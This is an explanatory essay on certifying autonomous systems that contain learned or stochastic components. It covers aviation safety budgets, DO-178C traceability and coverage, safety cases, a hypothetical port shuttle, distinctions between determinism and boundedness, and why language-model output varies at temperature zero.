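# Certifying autonomous systems that contain stochastic components

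## What certification and a safety case ask for

Certification is a formal finding, by an authority or an accredited body, that a product meets stated safety requirements. Airliners, railway signalling systems and many medical devices need it before they enter service. Autonomous systems, which act with little or no human supervision, are harder to certify because many contain learned components, whose behaviour engineers fitted to data by training instead of writing it out themselves. Some learned components are also stochastic, meaning that their outputs for a given recorded input follow a probability distribution and can differ from one run to the next. A common argument is that no safety-critical system containing such a component can be certified. Judging that argument requires knowing what an authority finds when it certifies something and what evidence it accepts for parts that involve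 no learning.

Civil aviation is a good example because its regulators publish their numbers. In the United States, section 25.1309 of the airworthiness rules for large airplanes covers equipment and systems. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), describes one acceptable way to comply with that section. It is guidance, not law, and an applicant may propose another method. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses the same severity classes and probability terms.

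A certification finding covers a whole product, which EASA's *Development Assurance Considerations in Product Certification* (2024) defines as an aircraft, an engine, a propeller or an auxiliary power unit. Smaller articles can receive their own authorisation, but under section 25.1309 the applicant must still show that the systems are safe as installed, both individually and in relation to each other. The finding also depends on the manufacturer building the airplane to the approved design and the operator flying and maintaining it by approved procedures. The FAA wants convincing evidence that a catastrophic condition will not occur in service under those conditions, and the finding does not extend to an airplane flown in any other way.

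### From hazard to tolerable frequency

A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm, such as moving towards an undetected person. Aviation regulators use a slightly narrower term, "failure condition", for a condition that affects the airplane or people and to which one or more failures or errors contribute. Applicants look for these conditions early in the design, in a functional hazard assessment. Engineers take each function of the airplane, such as slowing down on the runway, and work out what would happen if it were lost or operated wrongly, both alone and together with the loss of other functions. They rely on service experience and judgment to identify these conditions. Later analysis depends on the resulting list, so engineers don't calculate a probability for a condition they missed.

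Each condition then receives a severity class, and the class fixes how often the condition may occur.

| Failure condition | Typical effect | Tolerable frequency | Average probability per flight hour | Software level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Multiple fatalities, usually with loss of the airplane | Extremely improbable | On the order of 10⁻⁹ or less | A |
| Hazardous | Large reduction in safety margins; serious or fatal injury to a small number of people other than the flight crew | Extremely remote | On the order of 10⁻⁷ or less | B |
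| Major | Significant reduction in safety margins; possible injuries | Remote | On the order of 10⁻⁵ or less | C |
| Minor | Slight reduction in safety margins; some discomfort | Probable | On the order of 10⁻³ or less | D |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No requirement | No requirement | E |

The classes and probabilities come from the FAA. The letters in the last column come from a separate standard, DO-178C, and grade the rigour of software development. The FAA gives the range for minor conditions for reference only and does not require applicants to calculate anything. For catastrophic conditions, it also requires that no single failure cause one. The exceptions are narrow, and an applicant may not use probabilities to argue that a single failure is too unlikely to count.

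The probability in the table is an average over the fleet. In principle engineers take the number of times they expect the condition to occur during the operating life of all airplanes of the type, and divide it by the total hours those airplanes will fly. In practice they usually calculate

average probability per flight hour = P(condition occurs on a flight of mean length) ÷ mean flight length in hours.

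Component failure data are rarely precise, so the FAA allows a factor of three in its strictest requirement: a calculated probability of 3 × 10⁻⁹ can meet a limit "on the order of" 10⁻⁹.

The figure of 10⁻⁹ goes back to the British certification of Concorde in the 1960s and to the civil airworthiness requirements that followed from it. According to the FAA's history, the British authority took severe accidents to occur about once in a million flight hours and roughly estimated that 10 per cent of them came from the design of the airplane's systems. That left a budget of 10⁻⁷ per hour for all such causes together. Adding up every hazard to check the total proved impractical, so the authority assumed that an airplane has no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

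10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

Neither the 10 per cent nor the hundred was measured. A thousand airplanes that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years accumulate 9 × 10⁷ hours. Over that time, one condition at the limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour would be expected to occur 0.09 times, which fits the FAA's verbal definition of "extremely improbable": not anticipated to occur in the life of all airplanes of the type. A hundred such conditions would be expected to cause nine catastrophes. However, the FAA does not present the numbers as accident-rate goals, and it does not accept a calculation as sufficient where experience indicates that the condition can occur. It keeps the old values because service experience has been acceptable when they were combined with fail-safe design and qualitative judgment. It applies the numbers only to "statistically controllable" contributors to a hazard,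 which excludes most of what goes wrong with software.

### Why hardware has a failure rate and software has a process

A random failure comes from physical wear or chance, as when a seal cracks or a solder joint opens. Engineers can estimate a seal's failure rate from thousands of identical seals in service, then combine it with the rates of other parts. Suppose an airplane loses a critical function only when two independent channels both fail. Each channel fails at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour, both work at take-off, and the mean flight lasts five hours. The chance of losing both on one flight is about (5 × 10⁻⁵)² = 2.5 × 10⁻⁹, or 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, which is within the limit for a catastrophic condition. Engineers can reach this figure without observing a billion hours of flight, but multiplying the probabilities is valid only because the channels are independent.

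A systematic failure comes from a design error and recurs whenever the same conditions trigger it. Running the same program on two channels protects against a broken chip but not against an error in the program, because an input that triggers the error makes both channels fail at once. The probability that both fail is then no longer the square of the probability that one does. Under the FAA's definition, this counts as a single failure, because the term includes any set of failures that the applicant cannot show to be independent.

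A program with a design error also fails at some rate in a given pattern of use, because the conditions that trigger the error arise at some rate, but that rate is hard to determine beforehand. *Introduction to DO-178C*, by Rapita Systems, a company that sells verification tools for avionics software, gives the industry's position that there is no agreed way to calculate a failure rate for design errors. The layout of DO-178C is consistent with that position. In the list of its sections in the FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014), software reliability models appear only under "Alternative Methods", alongside exhaustive input testing and service history.

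Exhaustive testing would be sufficient evidence for a simple device. For complex systems, the FAA accepts that such testing may be impossible, because nobody can determine all the system's states, or impractical, because it would take too many tests. Applicants may instead offer development assurance, which is planned and systematic work to show, with adequate confidence, that they have found and corrected the errors in requirements, design and implementation.

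How much of this work is required depends on the assurance level, which is the rigour a component needs given how severe the consequences of its failure would be. DASA, Australia's Defence Aviation Safety Authority, bases the level on the worst credible failure condition. The level is assigned first to a function, such as wheel braking, and then to the hardware and software items that perform it. Level A applies to catastrophic conditions and level E to those with no effect on safety.

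Rapita Systems' *DO-178C Guidance* lists the five software levels in a table with a column of failure rates, which is easy to misread. The 10⁻⁹ listed for level A applies to the failure condition, which engineers analyse at the level of the whole airplane and its systems. It is not a measured property of the software, and Rapita says there is no agreed way to calculate a failure rate for design errors. Certification therefore does not require conventional flight software to demonstrate fewer than one failure in a billion hours, and a critic who insists that a neural network must first do so is adding a requirement. Conventional software is excused from this demonstration because it goes through the DO-178C process, and it remains to be seen how much of that process a neural network can go through.

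### Traceability and coverage, with and without a neural network

RTCA, an American standards body for aviation, issued DO-178C in December 2011. The standard centers on a chain of documents. Engineers write high-level requirements for the software, refine them into low-level requirements and an architecture, write source code from those, and record the links. These links, which the standard calls traceability, connect each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it, and each piece of code back to a requirement, so a reviewer can find out why any line is there.

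Testers also derive their cases from the requirements, using both normal and abnormal inputs. They then measure structural coverage, the share of the program's structure that those tests executed. Level C requires every statement to have run. Level B also requires every decision to have been both true and false, and level A further requires the tests to show that each condition within a decision can change the result on its own. Suppose a rule deploys the wing spoilers only if the wheels are on the ground and the thrust levers are at idle. Three tests are enough for level A, one with both conditions true and one for each condition being false while the other is true. If some code remains unexecuted after all the requirements-based tests, then a test is missing, a requirement is missing, or the program contains code that nobody asked for.

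Coverage shows engineers when their tests have left part of a program unexamined. Even full coverage does not prove the program correct, because a line with a wrong threshold can run a hundred times and still be wrong. For a neural network, coverage does not show when the tests have left part of it unexamined.

A network repeats one operation layer after layer. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the products, and passes on the sum, often after replacing a negative sum with zero. The program that does this is a short set of loops, and DO-178C suits it well enough. But the loops could be the same in a network that detects pedestrians and in one that detects nothing. The difference lies in the weights, which may number in the millions and get their values from training. No requirement specifies the value of an individual weight, and no engineer can point to the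 weights that implement the detection of a crouching person. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, write that direct links between requirement and implementation are hard to capture because people cannot interpret the weights.

Coverage is even less useful for a neural network, because every input exercises all the units to some degree. As Bezzecchi and colleagues observe, a single test case can give 100 per cent coverage. Even the decision on whether a sum is negative normally comes out both ways within one image, because thousands of units produce a mix of positive and negative sums. Full coverage can therefore show the tester only how the network treats one image.

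DO-178C has a separate verification step for data that influence a program's behaviour, which it calls parameter data items, and an applicant might argue that a network's weights belong in this category. The step works for a table of brake pressures, because an engineer can compare each entry with a requirement that states what the pressure should be. No such requirement exists for an individual weight. The difficulty begins earlier, with the high-level requirements. "Detect every pedestrian within 20 metres" is an acceptable one, but nobody can refine it into statements about pixels, which is why developers use a network. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the intended behaviour emerges from training and not from "shall" statements, which means that the training data partly serve as the specification.

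Much of traditional certification still applies to a neural network. The chips that run it have failure rates like any others. Engineers can freeze the weights, control their versions and check that the program on board computes the same function as the one they trained. They can also test the network from outside against its high-level requirement and count the failures. In *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), an SAE International committee reviewed existing standards for aerospace software, hardware and systems to see which of them fit machine learning. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the committee found traditional methods do not give enough confidence *on their own*. Other evidence might fill that gap, and EASA has begun to define such evidence under the name of learning assurance.

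### The safety case

When a standard fixes the list of evidence in advance, an applicant can largely work through it, but if the list no longer fits, someone has to argue that other evidence is good enough. They usually do this with a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement about the system that is either true or false. Evidence is an artefact that establishes facts, such as a test report or a proof. An argument is the rule that connects the evidence to the claim.

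People tend to leave out the argument, the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. For example, the claim might be that a brake controller applies full braking within 0.2 seconds of a stop command, and the evidence might be a log of 10,000 timed stops on a test bench. The log supports the claim only if the bench used the same hardware and software as the vehicle and the stops included the conditions that slow the controller down most. The argument is that both conditions hold, and a reviewer can challenge it separately from the log.

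A safety case breaks large claims into smaller ones until each rests on evidence. Lee and colleagues write that this worked in the classical cases from aerospace, rail and nuclear power because engineers had a precise specification, could identify the hazards systematically, and could count on the same inputs producing the same outputs. They conclude that the classical logic is insufficient by itself for AI systems. But they grant that traditional safety cases already handled probabilistic models of risk, and they define claims and evidence without mentioning determinism. A claim can therefore be about a probability, but it needs a different kind of argument to support it.

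For an autonomous system, the "given setting" in the definition has to be specified as an operational design domain, which states the conditions of place, speed, weather and traffic in which the system has to work. It is similar to the operating envelope in an airplane's flight manual. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) write in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* that nobody can assume safety guarantees hold outside this domain. Guarantees inside the domain still need evidence, because a network may not have learned to handle every situation the domain includes. Their example is a traffic sign detector in a car for the European market. A Chinese sign is outside the car's domain, but the network may also have failed to learn a rare European sign that is inside it.

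### The port shuttle

In this invented example, a driverless shuttle carries staff along a fenced route in a port. Three of its components matter here. A neural network detects pedestrians in the camera images. A language model reads a description of the scene and chooses the next manoeuvre, such as proceeding, slowing down or waiting. A conventional brake controller stops the vehicle on command. The operational design domain consists of the fenced route, speeds up to 5 m/s, visibility of at least 50 metres, no ice, and no traffic other than port staff on foot and vehicles at two marked crossings.

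The hazard that dominates everything else is the shuttle moving towards a person whom it has not detected or has not taken into account. On the aviation scale one death outside the crew would rank as hazardous, and two or more as catastrophic. The FAA has no say over port vehicles, and a real developer would have to agree a figure with whichever authority does. Borrowing the aviation limit for the hazardous class gives this top-level claim:

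> While the shuttle operates inside its operational design domain, it seriously injures or kills a person no more than 10⁻⁷ times per operating hour on average.

Ten such shuttles, each running 5,000 hours a year, would take 200 years to run the ten million hours in which the claim allows one such event.

Hodge and colleagues have engineers start from the safety requirements of the whole system and work out how each component can contribute to a hazard. For the shuttle, this gives three requirements. The detector must report any person close enough to be at risk, the language model must not choose a manoeuvre that takes the vehicle towards a reported person, and the brake controller must stop the vehicle when it receives the command.

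The brake controller poses no new problem. Its valves and circuits have failure rates, its code traces to requirements, and code coverage is a meaningful measure of how thoroughly that code was tested. For the detector, the developer has failure rates for the chips and a count of misses on test images, but cannot trace requirements to weights, and a single image brings code coverage to 100 per cent. The language model, also a neural network, has the same gaps, and it may also make different choices when given the same scene description twice, such as waiting the first time and proceeding the second.

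## Deterministic, repeatable, predictable and bounded are different properties

Non-determinism, randomness and unpredictability are different properties, and a component can have one without the others. None of them implies that nobody can put limits on what the component does, though people often draw that conclusion about components like the shuttle's language model.

### The definitions

Let y be a component's output, let x be the input that its user controls and records, such as a camera image, and let s be the internal state, meaning everything else that influences y. The domain is the set of inputs that can arise inside the operational design domain. The safe set S(x) contains the outputs that meet the safety requirement for input x. If x describes a person standing ten metres ahead, the safe set for the shuttle's language model contains "wait" but not "proceed".

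- Deterministic: y = f(x, s), so the same input and the same internal state always give the same output.
- Repeatable: the same recorded x always gives the same y, whatever happens to the parts of s that nobody recorded.
- Stochastic: the output for a recorded x is a random variable Y, drawn from a probability distribution P(y | x).
- Predictable: an engineer can know y before running the system.
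- Bounded: y lies in S(x) for every x in the domain, or does so with probability at least 1 − ε, where ε is a small stated number.
- Verifiable: a feasible procedure can establish the bound.

A component can be both deterministic and stochastic. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, usually drawing each token at random from a list of scored candidates. The random numbers typically come from a formula that starts from a number called the seed. Anyone who knows the prompt x, the seed and the rest of s can reproduce the answer y exactly, so y = f(x, s) holds. A user who records only the prompt and runs it again gets answers that vary.

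A system can be deterministic but not repeatable even when it makes no random draws. A language model's temperature setting controls how randomly it picks its next token, and at zero it always picks the highest-scoring one. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the AI company Thinking Machines explains that a server at this setting returns the same answers whenever it receives exactly the same set of requests. However, the server processes several users' requests together, and how many it handles at once slightly changes the arithmetic. A single user can't see or control the other requests, so that user's answers vary even though the server is deterministic. An accident investigator trying to replay the shuttle's last decision would have the same problem unless the shuttle logged everything that affected the decision.

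The probability in the definition of "bounded" can mean different things for stochastic and deterministic components. For a stochastic component, it can refer to repeated runs on a single input. For example, a language model might choose an unsafe manoeuvre in at most a fraction ε of many runs on the same scene. For a deterministic detector with frozen weights, the probability of missing the person in a given image is either 0 or 1. A miss rate of one in a thousand therefore describes the detector on a particular mix of images, and a mix with more rain or more crouching people will have a different rate. The rate of systematic failures in conventional software also depends on the mix of inputs.

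The more often the component acts, the smaller ε has to be. Suppose the language model makes one choice per second, every unsafe choice seriously injures someone, and nothing else on the shuttle intervenes. To stay within the shuttle's limit of 10⁻⁷ serious injuries per hour, ε would have to be at most 10⁻⁷ ÷ 3,600, or about 3 × 10⁻¹¹ per choice.

### Five hard cases

A relay is a switch that opens or closes when it receives a current. Suppose relays of one type fail at random at a rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour, so that about one in a thousand fails within 1,000 hours. Someone who knew every flaw in the metal could perhaps predict when a particular relay would fail, but no engineer knows that much, so the relay is stochastic for practical purposes. Engineers can still bound the failure rate, and they verify the bound by counting failures among thousands of relays.

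A double pendulum, made of one rod hinged to the end of another, moves according to Newton's laws with no randomness. But its motion can be chaotic, so a tiny difference in the starting position grows exponentially. If the difference grows tenfold every second, an error of a millionth of a radian becomes one radian, about 57 degrees, after six seconds. Two releases from the same recorded position therefore soon diverge. Yet the tip can never be further from the pivot than the combined length of the rods, so a fence at that distance protects people even when the motion can't be predicted.

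A fixed neural network can be deterministic and repeatable but still unsafe. Suppose the shuttle's detector reports a person in one image, but reports nobody after someone changes a few pixels by an amount too small to see. Running it again on either image gives the same answer as before. The second answer lies outside the safe set because the person is still in the picture, and it disproves the claim that the detector always reports people. A probability bound over a stated mix of images may still hold, and for some networks researchers can prove that no small change to a given image flips the answer.

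Suppose the shuttle's controller picks at random among safe actions. The shuttle is travelling at 5 m/s towards a person 20 metres ahead, and the controller draws a braking rate of either 2 or 3 m/s². The stopping distance is v²/2a, which gives 6.3 or 4.2 metres, so the shuttle stops well short either way. An engineer can verify this by checking both actions, without knowing how likely each one is. However, the set of safe actions must reflect what the vehicle has already begun to do. Passing an obstacle on either side may be safe, but a controller that keeps switching between left and right can drive straight into it.

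The remaining case is a motion planner that samples paths at random, with a check on each path before the vehicle follows it.

| Case | Deterministic | Repeatable | Stochastic | Predictable | Bounded | Verifiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relay with a known failure rate | Not in any usable sense | No | Yes | The rate, but not the moment of failure | With probability 1 − ε | Yes, by counting failures |
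| Random planner with checked paths | Yes, if s includes the seed | Only if someone records the seed | Yes | No | Yes, if the checker and the fallback are sound | Yes, by verifying both |
| Chaotic pendulum | Yes | No, because measurements have limited precision | Only as a model of measurement error | For a few seconds | Yes, by the length of the rods | Yes, by measuring them |
| Fixed network whose answer flips | Yes | Yes, for the same image file | No | Only by running a copy | Not for every image | A miss rate, for a stated mix of images |
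| Random choice among safe actions | Yes, if s includes the seed | Only if someone records the seed | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, by checking each action |

### Random planners with checked outputs

A motion planner works out a path for the vehicle. One common type places random points in the space around the vehicle, joins pairs that a clear segment can connect, and stops when a chain of segments reaches the goal. Two runs on the same map usually give different paths. Suppose the shuttle has such a planner and a conventional program that checks its paths. The checker accepts a path only if it stays at least two metres from every reported person and obstacle and lets the shuttle stop within the distance it can see. If no path passes in time, the shuttle brakes.

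The randomness then affects which acceptable path the shuttle takes and how often it has to stop because it hasn't found one. If each candidate path independently has a 30 per cent chance of passing and there is time to try ten, all ten fail with probability 0.7¹⁰, or about 3 per cent. Stopping delays the shuttle but injures nobody as long as braking is safe at that point. The engineer therefore has to verify the checker and the braking, rather than every path the planner might produce.

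A small error in the checker can make a much larger share of accepted paths unsafe, because the planner keeps proposing paths until one passes. Let q be the share of proposed paths that are safe and pass, and h the share that are unsafe and pass because of the error. An accepted path is then unsafe with probability h ÷ (q + h). If q is 0.3 and h is 0.001, that is about 0.3 per cent. In a crowded yard where q falls to 0.01, it rises to 9 per cent, although the checker has not changed. The checker also considers only people the detector has reported, so a path can pass every check and still lead towards someone the detector missed.

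*LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (Mandl, Mandl and Häusl, 2026) proposes a similar arrangement for language models that help write software in regulated industries. Before the model runs, engineers define the properties the result must have and the conditions for ending the task. The model may produce different changes on different runs, but no change becomes part of the official software until it passes the checks. A developer can spend hours on such a check, but a moving shuttle must complete its check in a fraction of a second.

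### What the software standards require

DO-178B, the 1992 predecessor of DO-178C, has an explicit rule about determinism, but it applies to the tools engineers use to develop and test software. A tool must be "qualified" if engineers want to rely on its output without verifying it another way, and only deterministic tools can qualify. Kornecki (2007), in *Software Development Tools for Safety-Critical, Real-Time Systems Handbook*, quotes the definition, which requires a tool to produce the same output from the same input data in the same environment. He points out that the definition doesn't cover how the tool arrives at the output.

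The FAA thought people often read this rule too strictly. Under its *Order 8110.49* (2003), a tool whose output varied could still count as deterministic if the applicant showed that every possible variation was correct. "This results in a bounded problem," the FAA wrote. Its example was a drawing tool that stores diagrams in data tables. The user does not control the order of the table entries, which affects the output, but an engineer can show that the output is correct in any order. The FAA used "deterministic" for what the definitions above call bounded and verifiable.

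It made an exception for tools that affect the executable image, the program file that goes into the aircraft. The strict reading applies to generating that file, so the output must be identical every time. This helps ensure that the program on board is the one the engineers tested, but it doesn't limit what the program does when it runs. For example, a compiler can turn the source code of a random planner into the same file on every build.

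Industry found even the strict reading hard to apply. *Assessment of Software Development Tools for Safety-Critical, Real-Time Systems*, a companion to Kornecki's handbook that the FAA also published, drew on surveys and interviews with companies. Company representatives did not know how to show that a tool was deterministic, and the researchers concluded that the requirement did not appear to be realistically testable. One vendor cited more than 6,000 models that users had built with its tool, but conceded that these had tested determinism only implicitly. The researchers themselves rejected the FAA's wider reading because a rule that gives two outputs for one input is not a mathematical function. That argument holds for the tool, but a requirement can still allow several correct outputs. The researchers also treated a one-to-one match between inputs and outputs as the purest form of determinism,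 but determinism does not require one. A brake controller that applies full braking in response to many different inputs is still deterministic.

RTCA issued a separate document on tools, DO-330, together with DO-178C, and the FAA's *AC 20-115D* recognises both. Determinism remains a concern for tools under DO-330. *FTP1015 DO-330/ED-215 Annex A Table T-10 TQL 5* (2020), from the Forum for Aeronautical Software (FAS), a user group of RTCA and its European counterpart EUROCAE, covers the least demanding qualification level. Even at that level, it lists the means of ensuring a tool's determinism among the considerations that a plan should cover, citing DO-330. The FAA's wider reading no longer appears in its order, because the FAA deleted twelve chapters, including the one on tools, with its *Software Approval Guidelines* (2018). Other circulars covered the topics of those chapters, or the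 FAA had dropped the topics. The 2003 passage is therefore evidence of how a regulator once reasoned about varying output, but an applicant cannot cite it as current policy.

*ESBMC* (2026), a survey of a software verification program of that name, argues that a certificate of correctness from a tool that includes a language model is meaningful only if the tool can regenerate it on demand. This seems too strict when the model only proposes a step in a proof and a conventional program checks it. Engineers can store the proof and check it again, even if the model would never propose it twice. The FAA's 2003 order likewise required no qualification for a tool whose results another verification activity confirmed. The survey's argument is stronger when the model writes the specification, because a checker then has nothing independent to compare the specification with.

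The case for requiring determinism is less direct for airborne software. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) argues that DO-178C's traceability assumes a given input leads to one output, which either meets the specification or does not. If the output varies by design, it argues, repeating a test cannot verify that the behaviour is unambiguous. But a requirement can be unambiguous and still allow many outputs. "Stop at least five metres short of the person" is clear, and both braking rates in the earlier example satisfy it. Similarly, when real-time engineers call timing "deterministic", they mean that a sequence of instructions finishes within a predictable and bounded time, even if some runs take longer than others.

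### The argument against certification, premise by premise

The common argument runs as follows:

> Certification needs bounded behaviour. Bounds need determinism. Learned components are not deterministic. So no authority can certify a system that contains one.

Certification requires bounded behaviour, but the bound can be a probability. If an authority required y to lie in S(x) without exception, it would have to reject the relay and every airplane. The bound applies to the product as a whole, and the demands on each component depend on what its failure can cause. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (2022) argues that a machine-learning system can satisfy DO-178C's objectives for level D, which covers minor failure conditions, despite major incompatibilities with traditional development. At more critical levels, a developer can sometimes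 bound the product's behaviour by placing a simpler monitor around the learned component.

A system can be bounded without being deterministic, as the relay and the random braking controller are. Determinism also does not guarantee the bound that matters, since the network with the flipped answer is deterministic and lacks it.

Determinism reduces the number of test runs needed for each input. If a deterministic component passes a test, it will pass again whenever the same input and state recur. A stochastic component that fails on a given scene once in a hundred runs will pass a single test 99 per cent of the time. To rule out a failure rate that high with 95 per cent confidence, a tester needs about 300 passes in a row, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is roughly 0.05. But 300 runs per input is a small number compared with the number of possible inputs. A greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 levels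 per pixel, has about 10²⁴⁰⁸² possible versions. No tester can run them all even once, so whether the component is deterministic or stochastic, the developer needs some reason to believe that the tested images represent the rest.

For conventional software, part of that reason comes from its structure. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) contrasts neural networks with deterministic code, which engineers can validate systematically against defined requirements. It also says that no commercial aircraft crash has been attributed to a failure in software certified under DO-178. If that is right, it is evidence for the whole process of requirements, reviews, traceability and tests, and does not show how much determinism contributed. A frozen network running on fixed arithmetic is also deterministic code, but engineers still cannot validate it that way.

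Aviation sources disagree, at least in their wording, about whether learned components are deterministic. On the web page for its AI working group, *WG-114*, EUROCAE describes AI as having "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities", unlike other avionics software. *Autonomous Advanced Aerial Mobility* (2023) attributes the difficulty of verifying neural networks partly to their "non-deterministic nature". Bezzecchi and colleagues, however, write that learned outputs are "neither random nor unpredictable", because they are statistically consistent with the training data and similar inputs get consistent responses.

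Bezzecchi and colleagues are right about randomness in a frozen detector, but calling its outputs "probabilistic" invites confusion. A detector may report "person, 0.93", which looks like a probability, but it can report the same number every time it processes the same image. Their claim about predictability is weaker. Engineers can often estimate how a network will perform over many images, but they usually learn its answer to a new image only by running it. The flipped answer is also an exception to the rule that similar inputs get consistent responses, and Bezzecchi and colleagues list edge cases among the unsolved problems.

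EUROCAE's phrase fits a language model that samples its tokens at random. It also fits a system that keeps learning in service, at least from the user's side, because its weights are part of s and they change. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA separates "learned" from "learning" AI for this reason and will begin by approving only models that stay fixed after deployment. For a frozen detector, the phrase seems to confuse how the network runs with how developers produced it. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* quotes a joint study by EASA and the company Daedalean, which describes the link between requirements and implementation as "statistical rather than deterministic". This description concerns development and applies even to a network that always gives the same output for the same input. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems*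 (2023) also locates the certification gap in traceability.

So the argument fails because one premise is false and another doesn't hold for many learned components. There is also evidence against its conclusion. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA and Collins Aerospace have agreed on a means of compliance at level D for a small neural network that suggests cruising altitudes to pilots.

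A better argument would rely on verification instead of determinism. Certification needs a verified bound, so if no feasible procedure can establish that bound at the required ε for a given component, an authority cannot rely on the component for this function. It is plausible that no such procedure exists for the shuttle's language model at 3 × 10⁻¹¹ per choice, but much less plausible for a small network with a few numerical inputs and a minor role.

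### The comparison with licensed humans

Pilots and drivers are neither deterministic nor fully specified. The same pilot may handle two similar landings differently, and no document sets out how a pilot will respond to every situation. Authorities still license them after checking their knowledge, health and performance on a sample of tasks. An objector can fairly ask why a learned component should meet a stricter standard.

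One reply is that a pilot who flies recklessly can lose a licence or go to prison, while a neural network can't be punished in these ways. The FAA's AI roadmap includes a warning against personifying AI, according to Bezzecchi and colleagues. Accountability has to rest with the designers and developers, and applicants will have to show that the system's decisions are traceable to requirements and that humans can understand or oversee them. This establishes who is responsible for a failure, but it doesn't explain why an examination would be poor evidence of safety, since a court can hold a manufacturer responsible whatever kind of evidence the manufacturer relied on.

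The stronger reply is that an examiner can draw a broad conclusion from a short driving test on a few streets because the candidate is human. Long experience with other drivers shows that someone who stops for a child in a red coat will also stop for one in a blue coat. There is no such experience with a new network, and the flipped answer shows how badly the same inference can go wrong.

The objector can answer that a network can be tested on millions of scenes, far more than a human driver, and that the result holds for every identical copy. This is a real advantage, but the copies also share the same weaknesses, whereas those of human drivers partly differ. If a detector misses a person in an image, every shuttle with that detector will miss the same person in the same image.

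The comparison counts against the idea that safety requires determinism. The British authority derived its budget for Concorde from the accident rate of airplanes flown by human crews, whose behaviour varies. The port could similarly set the shuttle's limit from the injury record of its human drivers, if it has kept one. The developer would still have to show that the shuttle meets that limit.

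## Why output varies at temperature zero

Even at temperature zero, a language model on a shared server can give different answers to the same prompt. The number of requests in progress slightly changes how the arithmetic is rounded, which is sometimes enough to change which token ranks first. Vehicles and robots can have this problem too, and their output can also vary because of their sensors, message timing and random noise inside the model.

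### From scores to tokens

The model gives every token in its vocabulary a score z. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) ÷ Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Under this formula, at temperature T, the top token is exp((z₁ − z₂) / T) times as likely as the runner-up. Suppose their scores are 12.01 and 11.99, and all other tokens score far lower. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are 50.5 and 49.5 per cent. At 0.01 they are 88 and 12 per cent, and at 0.001 the top token is about 500 million times as likely as the runner-up. As T approaches zero, the top token's probability approaches 1.

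Setting T = 0 in the formula would mean dividing by zero, so the software instead picks the token with the highest score, a method called greedy decoding. If two tokens tie exactly, it applies a fixed rule, such as picking the one with the lower number in the vocabulary. Greedy decoding uses no random numbers, so for a given prompt the answer can change only if the scores change.

### Why the order of addition matters

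Calculating a score consists mostly of sums, many with thousands of terms. Computers store each number with a limited number of digits. Language models often use bfloat16, a 16-bit format with 7 bits for the fraction. Between 8 and 16, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are 2³ ÷ 2⁷ = 0.0625 apart, so the closest neighbours of 12 are 11.9375 and 12.0625. Scores of 12.01 and 11.99 both round to 12, which turns a narrow lead into a tie.

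Rounding also makes the result of a sum depend on the order of its terms. Suppose token A's score is the sum of 6, 6, 0.03 and 0.03, and token B's is the sum of 6, 6, 0.04 and −0.02. The exact totals are 12.06 and 12.02, so A should win. If a computer rounds to bfloat16 after every addition, the winner depends on how it groups the four terms a, b, c and d:

| | (a + b) + (c + d) | ((a + b) + c) + d |
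|---|---|---|
| Token A | 12 + 0.06 gives 12.0625 | 12 + 0.03 gives 12, and adding 0.03 again gives 12 |
| Token B | 12 + 0.02 gives 12 | 12 + 0.04 gives 12.0625, and subtracting 0.02 leaves 12.0625 |
| Greedy choice | A | B |

Chips usually keep running sums in a finer format and round only when they store a result, so the order of addition changes a single sum less than it would if they rounded after every step. But a language model passes its rounded results through dozens of layers, and small differences in one layer carry into the next. Finer formats have the same problem on a smaller scale. Thinking Machines added eight floating-point numbers, whose true total is zero, in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different results.

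### Why the order changes from run to run

Large models usually run on graphics processors (GPUs), which have many cores working in parallel. To keep the cores busy, a server processes several users' requests together in a batch. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a chip with two cores adds four numbers for each request. If the batch holds one request, the cores split the sum and each adds two of the numbers, which gives (a + b) + (c + d). If the batch holds four requests, each core handles whole requests and adds each request's numbers in sequence, which gives ((a + b) + c) + d. Another user's request can therefore change the choice from A to B, although none of that user's text enters the calculation.

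Researchers have disagreed about why the order of additions changes. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, attribute it to the scheduling of parallel threads, so that the order would depend on which core finishes first. Thinking Machines quote that explanation and reject it as incomplete. They multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU and got identical bits every time. Some GPU operations do add numbers in order of arrival, but a language model normally uses none of them when it generates text. The cause matters for a vehicle because a computer that always handles one request at a time would avoid variation caused by batch size, but not variation caused by thread scheduling.

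### How often the top token changes

The top two tokens swap when rounding reduces the gap between their scores by more than its original size. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, measured both the gaps and the changes by running three language models with greedy decoding on three types of GPU. The top two scores were usually far apart, with a median gap between 4 and 19 depending on the model, but about 1 per cent of positions had a gap below 0.1. In bfloat16, moving from one GPU type to another typically changed the gap by 0.063.

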